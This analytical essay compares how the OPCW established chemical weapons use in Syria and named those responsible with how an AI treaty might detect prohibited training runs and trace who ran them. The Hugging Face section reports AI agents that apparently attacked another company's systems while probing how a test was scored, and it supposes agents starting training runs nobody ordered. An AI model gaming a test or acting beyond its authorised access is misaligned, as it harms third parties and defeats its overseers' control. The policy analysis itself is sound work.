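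Since 2018 the OPCW's Secretariat has had a duty to preserve evidence on Syria and give it to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). The UN General Assembly created the IIIM in December 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria and prepare files for prosecutors. It helps national prosecutors rather than trying cases itself. National prosecutors mattered more than usual because Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the war to that court.

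Laboratory results and witness statements are more useful to prosecutors than the IIT's conclusions, because a judge who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt cannot simply adopt a finding that rests on reasonable grounds. Prosecutors must prove that a chemical attack happened before anyone can be convicted of ordering it, so the evidence of use saves them a lot of work.

The best-known case concerns the 2013 Ghouta attack, in which UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used but did not name who used it. In November 2023 French investigating judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over the attack. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled the warrant because Assad was still president when the judges issued it, and a serving head of state is immune from arrest by foreign courts. He had lost office by then, so the judges could issue a new warrant, and did so within days.

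Prosecutors who have their own witnesses and investigators can therefore use a finding that chemical weapons were used to build a case against a suspect, even if no international body has named who was responsible. But better evidence about the sarin could not have kept the first French warrant valid, because the obstacle was that Assad was still president. The IIT could name his air force while he was in power, but the French courts had to wait until he fell before they could pursue him.

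In March 2026 the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of 40 countries and the European Union, noted other proceedings over chemical weapons under way in several member states, which it did not name. Its members also promised to cooperate with criminal investigations as far as they could.

### What the new government found

Syria's new government has given the OPCW much more access to evidence. Since March 2025, OPCW teams have visited declared and suspected sites, taken samples and interviewed former experts from the weapons programme, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian human rights group SNHR. In October 2025, the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in the country.

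The teams have many sites to check. Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe that there were another 100 sites. In April 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that it had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) reported from a Security Council briefing that by September Syria had found another production facility, along with a chemical used to make nerve agents. The list of facilities that the OPCW had finished checking was therefore incomplete.

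In June 2026, after the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions the old government had left out. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and other equipment, so they contained no sarin. SANA reported that in early November an OPCW team found more equipment suspected of being for the production or use of chemical weapons.

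The documents Syria has handed over may matter more to prosecutors. Sheikhani said in October 2026 that they describe how the programme made, stored and transported chemicals, who ordered their use, and what the programme's staff did. Syria's state news agency carried his account, and nobody outside the OPCW and the Syrian government has been able to check it. He also said that Syria had provided witness lists that the IIT had requested.

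Destroying weapons quickly can conflict with prosecuting the people who used them, because a bomb casing is also evidence. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) allows Syria to destroy dangerous finds where they lie without the Council's prior approval, but the method must take account of the need to preserve evidence of use. Abdulghany wants every destruction plan to include documentation, samples and custody records. This is reasonable because a prosecutor may need to compare a bomb found in 2026 with fragments from Ltamenah, and a photograph might not be enough.

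### What Syria still owes after Assad

A change of government does not create a new state, so Syria remains the same party to the Convention. In July 2025 the OPCW (2025) confirmed that the principles of the 2013 decisions on destroying Syria's weapons were still in force. The new government therefore has to find and destroy weapons that its enemies in the former government hid. Syria as a state also remains responsible for what its air force did at Ltamenah, while criminal guilt belongs to the people who ordered, carried out or helped with the attacks.

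In October 2025 the Council renamed its standing agenda item to refer to the "Assad-Era" programme. The new name makes clear whose programme it was, but Syria still has all its obligations, and Assad is not able to give inspectors access to storage sites.

The suspension also outlasted the government it was aimed at. President Ahmad al-Sharaa led the offensive that overthrew Assad, yet his government could not vote at the OPCW for its first nineteen months. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had met all three of the Council's demands. Syria still had not met them all in the summer of 2026, when 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised remained unresolved.

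The members instead changed the test for restoring Syria's rights. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore them "taking into account any progress made", and included a statement that this set no precedent. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored them by consensus, on a proposal from 67 states. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to the German broadcaster DW. The decision neither certified that Syria's declaration was complete nor cleared anyone of a crime.

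This was probably the right decision. A government cannot declare weapons it has not found, and details of the old programme were kept from most of the Syrian state. Continuing to penalise the officials who were opening the sites would have given them less reason to cooperate. But the members replaced a fairly clear test with one that depends on their judgement, and another suspended government might now hope for the same treatment despite the line about precedent. Some exceptional measures remain. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reported that Syria asked in November 2026 for a timetable to end them.

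### Whether separation caused the delay

Separating the two findings explains only part of the four-year wait over Ltamenah. For the nineteen months between the closure of the JIM, after Russia's vetoes, and the start of the IIT's work, no international team was investigating who carried out the attacks. Another year passed between the IIT's report and the suspension, while governments set a deadline, waited for it to expire and arranged a vote. The pandemic, which kept the Council from meeting in person in the spring of 2020, probably added to the delay.

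The IIT's own investigation took only about nine months. A single team might have saved most of that time by looking for the perpetrator while it established that chemical weapons had been used, and would probably have collected better evidence. Separating the two findings did much more harm at Kafr Zeita, where the IIT had to wait more than five years for the FFM.

Khan Shaykhun is the best evidence that two stages can be quick. The FFM and the JIM together took less than seven months after the attack to reach the naming of a government, because the JIM already existed and started as soon as it could. But Syria kept its vote at the OPCW for another three and a half years. Faster identification would not have brought a faster penalty unless enough governments had been ready to impose one.

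The case for separation is that a finding of use can survive when states block the naming of a perpetrator. The FFM published its first report on Ltamenah fifteen days before the JIM closed, and its second when no international body had the power to name a perpetrator. Two years later the IIT could build on both. If the JIM had also had to establish use, Russia's veto would have stopped that work too.

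However, the FFM survived because it answered to the OPCW's Director-General and not to the Security Council. An OPCW team that both established use and named perpetrators would have survived as well, but it would have been harder to create. The Director-General could set up the FFM on his own authority, whereas the power to name perpetrators took a contested vote of the whole membership. In 2014, a team limited to establishing use may have been the only kind the OPCW could create.

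Separating the two findings keeps the violation on record, but states may still dispute that it occurred. In 2015 Russia accepted the findings of the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) at least far enough to vote for an investigation into who was responsible. By 2020 Russia and Syria were alleging that the attacks had been faked. The FFM's reports on Ltamenah remained useful because the Investigation and Identification Team needed them to open its investigation, and the Conference of the States Parties needed only two thirds of the votes cast to act on the result.

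## Detecting a prohibited AI training run and identifying who ran it

Victims of a chlorine attack usually know that something has happened and can tell investigators where to look. A forbidden training run injures nobody while it is under way, and the data centre that hosts it may look like any other. A verifier (whoever checks compliance with an AI agreement) therefore has to search for a violation that nobody has reported.

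No international agreement limiting training runs was in force in October 2026. The month before, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but neither limits what anyone may train. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a draft treaty that illustrates what a limit might look like. They want governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, but acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

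### What the agreement would limit

Training adjusts the billions of internal numbers, called parameters, that determine how an AI model behaves. The draft's definition of a training run covers the first large run on a huge body of data and any later run that changes the parameters. Using a finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference, and the draft mostly allows it.

The draft agreement limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It forbids any run of more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. For models that already existed when the agreement began, it forbids further training above 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit operations instead. The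 10^24 limit is fairly low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

### A thousand chips for a month

The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, which it rates at 989 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a developer gets 40% of this from each of 1,000 chips:

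1,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price given with the draft, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a government or a large company. The next table gives the cost of other numbers of chips and what Scher and colleagues say about finding them.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard the chips are to find |
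|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | "Unclear" |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | Below this number, possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | The draft lets owners keep this many without monitoring |

A large cluster (a set of chips working together) is easy to find, but it can finish a prohibited training run within a day. Finding the building therefore doesn't help unless someone continuously monitors what the chips are doing. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take a month, which gives inspectors more time, but they may not know where it is.

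These times depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could reach the limit in two years, because they assume 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic that roughly doubles a chip's speed. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would need only about 12 days. Better training methods matter even more in the long run. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needed 1,000 chips for 29 days would need only about 110 chips for the same time two years later. The limit would have to fall too, and verifiers would have to look for smaller clusters, which are much harder to find. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

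### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, describes a system in which organisations that own or use large AI clusters would have to declare to a verifier what they own and what they run on it. A violator could then cheat in four ways, each giving the verifier a different starting point for identifying who is responsible.

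| Type of violation | What the verifier already knows about who did it |
|---|---|
| An organisation declares a forbidden run openly and hopes nobody objects | Who declared the run |
| An organisation declares a run but lies about its size, data or code | Who made the false declaration |
| Someone uses a declared cluster for an undeclared run | Who owns the cluster, but not necessarily who used it |
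| Someone uses an undeclared cluster | Perhaps nothing |

An organisation that declared its training run is easy to identify because the declaration names it, though there may still be a dispute about whether a parent company or a government was responsible. If the run was undeclared, a verifier could be sure that a violation occurred and have no idea who committed it.

### Evidence from chips and sensors

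Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods meant to check compliance on its own, so a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The layers are designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months at 40% utilization would perform about four times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The 1,000-chip run is therefore smaller than the violations the layers are meant to catch, and a verifier enforcing the treaty's limit would need more precise methods or much tighter control over where chips are.

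The most direct evidence would come from security features inside the chips. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record which code and data produced a model and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. If this worked, a verifier would have excellent evidence that the run occurred, but the signature would identify only the chip, and anyone with permission to use that chip could have started the run. The feature may also fail, since researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections from leading companies. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion by the paper's estimate.

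Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares the sample with the work the operator has declared. Training on many chips involves constant exchanges between them, so traffic that doesn't fit the declaration could reveal a hidden run. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and the verifier can't use encrypted traffic without the key. Because the taps sit inside the cluster, the verifier can learn which machines were working together but not necessarily who gave the instructions, since that person may be on another continent.

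Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature, which the verifier uses to estimate how much work the chips did. The verifier then subtracts the work the operator declared. The run in the example takes about 700,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). That is almost 10% of a month's capacity in a data centre with 10,000 chips, which careful accounting might detect. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, it is only 1%. Baker and colleagues expect the method to suit cases where fairly large errors are acceptable.

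A shortfall in the accounts is also weak evidence of what happened, because an honest company may have written inefficient code that made its declared work take longer than the verifier's estimate allows. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about a physical restriction, in which inspectors connect chips in small groups, for example of 128, with links between groups that are fast enough for a model's answers but too slow for training. This might prevent a forbidden run without anyone having to recognise one. A power meter can at most lead investigators to a rack of machines, which doesn't establish who was responsible.

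All three kinds of technical evidence therefore lead to a place and some equipment, much as the evidence at Kafr Zeita led to a type of helicopter. This may be nearly enough to identify who ran the training if one company owns the data centre and only its own staff use it, but if hundreds of customers rent machines there by the hour, investigators still have to do most of the work of finding out which customer was responsible.

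Confidentiality makes it harder to get from detecting a violation to identifying who is responsible. Companies and governments will not let a rival read their code or copy their models, so Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on secured computers that might release only a yes or no on compliance. This is a sensible way to get states to accept checks, but a "no" would not identify who ran the training. To find that out, an investigator would need the operator to hand over much more information. The proposal allows for this when findings are ambiguous, in which case verifiers could ask for longer outputs or even inspect the code directly. A treaty meant to identify those responsible would have to provide for that kind of access after a clear finding too.

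### Evidence from employees and spies

The other three layers rely on the people who know about a run, and they are much more useful for identification.

In a whistleblower programme, employees can tell the verifier about violations in confidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so that an employer could not tell who had talked. During the visit, an employee could check what the employer had declared about the employee's work and point out anything false. For example, an engineer might say that a supposed weather simulation was really a language model training run.

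People in different jobs would know about different parts of a violation. Engineers would know what they had trained, and maintenance staff might know of an undeclared data centre. Procurement and finance staff could say who had paid for it. The paper also lists the executives and officials who discussed, ordered or coordinated the violation. A verifier could learn more about who was responsible from one credible witness in that group than from all the sensors in the building.

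Interviews use the same people but do not depend on their wanting to help. If ten engineers have agreed on a false story, some will probably contradict one another about who assigned the work or when it began, and an interviewer can follow up on those contradictions. But people also get nervous or forget things, so an awkward interview is much weaker evidence of a run than a record from the chips.

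Whistleblower programmes and interviews work better when many people are involved in a training run. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. A government could use a much smaller and more loyal team for a secret run, and AI systems that write code may shrink the team further. Rewards for whistleblowers can also encourage false accusations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation, which the chip records could help with.

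The paper proposes that the two sides protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance what a verifier may ask employees. If the agreed list covers only whether a declaration is accurate, an employee who knows who ordered a forbidden run might never be asked. Investigators' mandates have long raised the same problem. It is easier to solve here when drafting the list than after a violation.

National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit informants without the suspected state's cooperation. They could discover a hidden cluster, and they are also the most likely to uncover a minister's order to a company. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other states would find it hard to check such intelligence, as they did with Britain's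 intelligence claims after Salisbury.

The six layers provide a good deal of redundancy for detecting a run, at least on paper, but much less for identifying who ran it. A whistleblower might still report a run that sensors and taps miss, but identifying who gave the order depends on a witness or an intercept, and better sensors will not make up for the lack of both.

### Records of chips, customers and models

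Ordinary business records could fill part of this gap. Under the draft treaty, each state would submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. States would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking at each stage where they are and who owns them.

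If inspectors then found 1,000 chips in an undeclared building, they could use the serial numbers to identify the last registered owner. They could question that owner first, but the owner may have sold the chips to a smuggler or lost them to a thief. Ukraine's tracing of the Illinka grenade's supply chain had the same limitation.

A 29-day run could also begin and end between two updates of the register. Or someone might put together 1,000 chips from 63 sets of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring. The draft forbids combining exempt sets this way and asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, but it does not require them to register every chip.

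Customer records can help identify who ran a training run on rented chips. A cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet, will normally have a contract, a payment history and a log of who connected and when. Banks already have to check that their clients are who they claim to be, a practice known as "know your customer". Baker and colleagues mention such checks only briefly, as a way to confirm that supposedly small users of AI models really are small. The same checks would help at least as much to identify who had rented 1,000 chips for a month. A shell company could pass a superficial check, so verifiers would also want to know who owned the customer.

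A violator could also spread the run over several providers. Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods may let separate data centres train one model together. Four companies might each rent out 250 chips to seemingly unrelated customers, and each company would see only a quarter of the job. Someone would have to compare the four companies' records to notice that a single bank account had paid for all four rentals.

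The finished model is also evidence, but having it does not prove a violation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by the middle of 2025, and anyone can download many of them. A company with such a model on its servers may therefore have broken no rule, or it may have trained an old model further, which the draft forbids above 10^23 operations. The 1,000 chips in the example could perform that many operations in about three days.

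To test where a model came from, a verifier can ask for the developer's training code, data and saved intermediate versions of the model, then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on computers it trusts and check whether the results approximately match. A match supports the developer's account of how it made the model. Baker and colleagues, who discuss a version of this called "proof-of-learning", warn that a clever developer might be able to fake records of training that never took place.

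This test works best for confirming a declaration, because the people behind a secret run will not volunteer their records. If investigators seize the records, a match would link the model to a particular run, and the location of the records would suggest which organisation was responsible. But a thief who stole the model could have stolen the records too. The comparison would be simpler if the model came from an approved run, because the draft lets the technical body obtain copies of those models. Investigators could check an unexplained model against the copies and perhaps find that it was stolen from a developer who had followed the rules.

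### From the chips to a government

Suppose investigators have established that 1,000 rented chips carried out a prohibited training run. They could trace responsibility through five parties, each of which might have an innocent explanation.

| Party | Evidence that would implicate it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Purchase and transfer records, together with proof that it knew about the run | It had leased the chips to somebody else |
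| Data centre operator | Altered logs or meters, or staff who say they knew | It could not see what its customer was running |
| Cloud customer | Contract, payments, connection logs, possession of the model | Somebody had stolen its account |
| Parent company | Budgets, instructions, use of the model in its products | Its subsidiary acted without permission |
| Government | Orders, funding, testimony from officials, use of the model by its agencies | It knew nothing about the run |

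The operator's excuse could well be true. Confidential Computing, a security feature on some AI chips, exists largely to let customers use a cloud company's machines without the company seeing their work. An operator that sells this service has a legitimate reason not to know what its customers are running. The excuse is much less convincing if someone has tampered with the meters, because that usually requires access to the building.

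Of the possible explanations, a stolen account would most easily lead investigators to the wrong party, because the customer records would all be genuine and would all point to the victim. The size of the run can help them judge whether theft is plausible. At $2 an hour for each chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in a different calculation, 700,000 chip-hours cost about $1.4 million. A small customer would presumably notice that bill, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on computing might not notice it within 29 days. Investigators would therefore also want to know whether the connections came from the customer's usual locations, whether its staff had planned the work and, most importantly, where the finished model went. A thief has to copy the model out to benefit from it, while a customer who ordered the run can leave it where it is.

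Investigators can also learn little about the parent company or the government from evidence about the account. To hold a state responsible for a private company's run, they would have to show, for example, that the government had ordered or controlled it. Technical records will hardly ever contain evidence of this, so it would have to come from documents, intercepted messages or witnesses. Duties to report violations might help, since a cloud company or government that failed to report a run it must have noticed would look complicit.

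Several states may be involved at once. In a discussion of forbidden research, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires somebody in another to operate chips in a third. Their draft is meant to make each state answerable for what happens in its own jurisdiction. Under it, states promise not to conduct forbidden training runs themselves and not to "permit" anyone in their jurisdiction to do so.

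Under that second promise, a state could break the agreement without being involved in the run, much as a state can break the Chemical Weapons Convention by failing to punish private users. Knowing where the run happened might then be enough to start a case against the country that hosts the chips, even if nobody had identified the user. But it is unclear whether a government "permits" a run that it could not reasonably have discovered. Most people would probably say that it does not permit a run by a thief who used a stolen account for 12 days, but that it does permit a third forbidden run at the same data centre after two warnings.

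### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An intrusion into computer systems in July 2026, though not a training run, shows how an event and its source can become known separately. Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

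Four days is extremely fast compared with the Syrian investigations. It was possible partly because OpenAI investigated its own systems and admitted what it found. A developer that had secretly trained a prohibited model would have strong reasons to do neither. Hugging Face was also a victim and wanted to find out what had happened, whereas a prohibited run on a developer's own chips would have no such victim. A run on a stolen account would be closer to this case, because the account's owner might discover and report the theft without knowing who committed it.

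The case also complicates what it means to identify who was responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from an attempt to understand how a test was being scored. If so, "OpenAI's agents did it" is correct, but it doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked.

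The five-party table is based on the assumption that a person decided to start the run. An AI agent with access to a company's cloud account might one day start one that nobody had asked for. The account would be genuine, the company would pay the bill, and the connections would come from the usual place, so every record would suggest that the company had ordered the run. Whistleblowers and interviews, the best sources on responsibility in other cases, might not correct that impression, because the employees would know nothing about the run. Investigators would need the agent's own logs, which probably only the suspected company would have.

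## Choosing who should name the violator of an AI agreement

The drafters of an AI agreement could have nobody name violators, or they could give that job to a separate body, the inspectors themselves or governments. All four options have precedents in chemical weapons cases, and their differences are clearest when the obvious suspect is innocent.

### One stolen account, four designs

In a hypothetical version of the 29-day training run on 1,000 rented chips, the data centre is in country A and belongs to a cloud company there. The account that rents the chips belongs to a software company in country B. On day 1, thieves in country C break into the account and start the job. On day 29, they copy the finished model to their own computers. On day 40, the verifier notices network traffic that fits no declared work. The cloud company deletes its connection logs after 90 days.

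Suppose a technical body is allowed to report only that a prohibited run took place, and does so on day 80. The report is correct and doesn't name a violator, but the case goes no further unless a government pursues it. Country A is best placed to investigate but may be the least willing, because the result could embarrass its own cloud company. The report also has to give the location so that other states can check it, and many readers will conclude from this that country A or the cloud company was responsible, much as readers of the FFM's reports drew their own conclusions from witnesses' mention of a helicopter.

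If a second body must identify the user, somebody will at least look for the thieves. But if governments take 20 days to consider the technical report, the second body starts on day 100, when the logs for the first ten days, which recorded the break-in, are already gone. The log showing where the model went on day 29 survives until day 119, so the investigators have 19 days to get it. If governments argued for three more weeks, that log would be lost too. The contract and payment records would remain, and because they are genuine and point to the software company in country B, the late start could lead the second body to accuse an innocent company.

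Drafters could avoid most of this by also requiring the technical body to copy and seal the logs on day 40, when it first noticed the traffic. All of the logs would then still exist, no matter who interpreted them later. The nuclear test-ban treaty gives its inspectors a similar duty to gather facts about a possible violator.

A single body that both establishes that the run happened and names the user would want the logs on day 40 anyway, and could question both companies that week. It has the best chance of finding the thieves, but it might be hasty. By day 45 it would have a contract, payments and an account name all implicating the company in country B, and only one odd login suggesting otherwise, which could take weeks to trace. If governments were pressing for a name, that company's would be the only one the body could give. Once it had accused the company in public, it would have to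 investigate its own mistake. Country B might also refuse to admit inspectors if it expected them to accuse one of its companies.

Governments could instead receive the logs and draw their own conclusions. A government with good spies in country C might identify the thieves within days, faster than any international body. A government without them would probably blame the company in country B. Neither would show the other its sources, so the disagreement could last indefinitely. A government might also know who was responsible and keep quiet because country C is an ally.

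### Judging an operator by its silence

Baker and colleagues list attribution among the challenges that go beyond verification methods. They ask how anyone would determine whether a cloud company or its customer was to blame, and whether a government had backed a company's violation. They tentatively suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should normally notice one on their own chips or territory before an international verifier does. A report could indicate that the reported party is complicit, while a failure to report could indicate that the company or government is itself complicit.

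The cloud company's silence is stronger evidence of complicity the more likely an innocent company was to notice the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance the company was complicit is 20% before its silence is considered, that a complicit company would stay silent 95% of the time, and that an innocent company reports whatever it notices.

| Chance that an innocent operator notices the run | Chance that an innocent operator stays silent | Chance that a silent operator is complicit |
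|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 90% | 21% |

If an innocent operator had only a 10% chance of noticing, its silence would be almost no evidence of guilt. The chance may well be that low for a company that sells Confidential Computing, which hides customers' work from the operator. Even if an innocent operator had a 90% chance of noticing, three in ten silent operators would be innocent, which is far too many to justify sanctions.

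The inference also gives operators a reason not to monitor their customers, because an operator that monitors them and misses something looks guilty, while one that has arranged to see nothing has an excuse. Drafters would therefore have to specify what every operator must monitor, such as power use and traffic between chips, and treat a failure to monitor as a violation in itself. Nobody would then have to guess whether the operator was complicit to charge it with that violation. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could define a party's refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation.

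A report can mislead investigators too. The cloud company in country A would report the account it could see, which belongs to the victim of the theft. A complicit operator might mislead them deliberately by reporting its customer before anyone asked. Either report would be good evidence that a run took place, but much weaker evidence of who was behind it.

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses, from requesting clarification to switching off chips or imposing part of a penalty. Switching off the chips suits a case with an unidentified user because it doesn't require a name. But at $2 an hour for each chip, closing a data centre with 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day in lost rent, and most of the customers affected would be innocent.

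Baker and colleagues intend partial penalties to stop a state from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones. The penalties work badly when the doubt is about who committed the violation. Charging a company 60% of a fine because it is 60% likely to be guilty means punishing an innocent company four times in ten.

Another proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), makes less provision for this problem. It divides the control of AI computing into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, with no separate stage for identifying a violator, and compares this with taxation. A tax auditor already has the taxpayer's name on the return, but inspectors who find an undeclared run may have no name. The proposal would link chips to their users through registries and customer checks. One of its examples of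 enforcement is fining a data centre after a violation, which would be unfair to the cloud company in country A if the company could not have known about the violation.

### Who decides under the draft treaty

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the articles on information, disputes and enforcement don't specifically assign anyone to identify who carried out a run. A technical body collects declarations, monitoring data and any intelligence that states choose to share. It must pass all of this unfiltered to the United States and China, which each verify compliance separately. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, determines whether there was a violation. This arrangement is closest to letting governments name violators from shared data.

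| Step | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern about another state | Any party | None |
| Acknowledge the concern | The accused state | 36 hours |
| Explain what happened | The accused state | 5 days |
| Approve an inspection of a suspected site | The Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Open the site to inspectors | The state where it is located | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
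| Determine that there was a violation | The Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Take "Protective Actions" | Any party with credible evidence | None; the Council reviews the action afterwards |

The deadlines apply to the accused state, not to the Council's ruling. Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act. Five days would be quick enough for the 29-day run, but a cluster of 100,000 chips could do the same amount of training in seven hours, long before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint.

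The procedure also applies only between states. If China complained about the run on the stolen account, country A would have five days to explain it and would presumably blame the customer in country B. Country B would reply that someone had stolen the account. The Council could have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend measures, but nobody would be obliged to find out which story was true.

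The problem is more serious if the suspect is the United States or China, because either could block an inspection of its own data centre. The Council acts by consensus, and the articles on its voting, on inspections and on disputes do not exclude an accused member. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, while the draft requires every Council member to agree before one can start.

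Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so the accused power could probably stop it from formally announcing that a run had taken place. No single government could block the FFM this way. Drafters could fix this by exempting findings of occurrence from the veto, which seems more useful than any of the deadlines.

The two vetoes exist because Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and they rely on each power's ability to act if the other cheats. The draft lets a state with "credible evidence" of a violation act without waiting for a ruling. Permitted actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes, but they must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

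A state that takes such an action has to publish a statement identifying the activities and equipment it has targeted, but not who was using them. Under the draft, states are also to assume that any unauthorised development above its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. A state could therefore attack a data centre without identifying anyone in it. This is defensible while a run is under way, since disabling the chips stops it whoever is responsible. But in the stolen-account case, a telephone call to country A might stop the run just as well, because the draft requires a state that discovers a prohibited run to report it and halt it. An attack before that call could hardly be a last resort. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but it works by consensus, so either power could presumably block a finding against itself.

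The design works better when the two powers agree and suspect somebody else. The two powers would not have to gather 28 votes, as governments at the OPCW did before they could make demands of Syria. But Country B would have little protection, because it would have no vote on the Council and would see only the evidence that the Council thought appropriate to provide.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

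The two governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they decided to establish a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The quoted passages do not define an incident.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Both presidents were due to attend a summit in Shenzhen the next day. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

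A warning of that kind identifies whose model it was, because the sender is reporting on itself. It is useful for accidents, such as an AI agent escaping its operator's control, but not for a secret training run, because the violator would have no reason to send one.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for using the planned US-China AI incident channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The channel would therefore depend on a domestic version of the reporting duty that Baker and colleagues propose, and would have the same problem when companies fail to notice incidents.

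The government receiving a warning would also have to decide whether to believe it. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Even if both governments immediately agreed on whose agents were involved, they might still need to investigate whether anyone had ordered the intrusion.

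An agreement with inspectors seems a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

### Flight MH17 and investigations without blame

Air accident investigators have worked for decades under a rule that separates causes from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit mistakes to investigators who are not trying to punish them.

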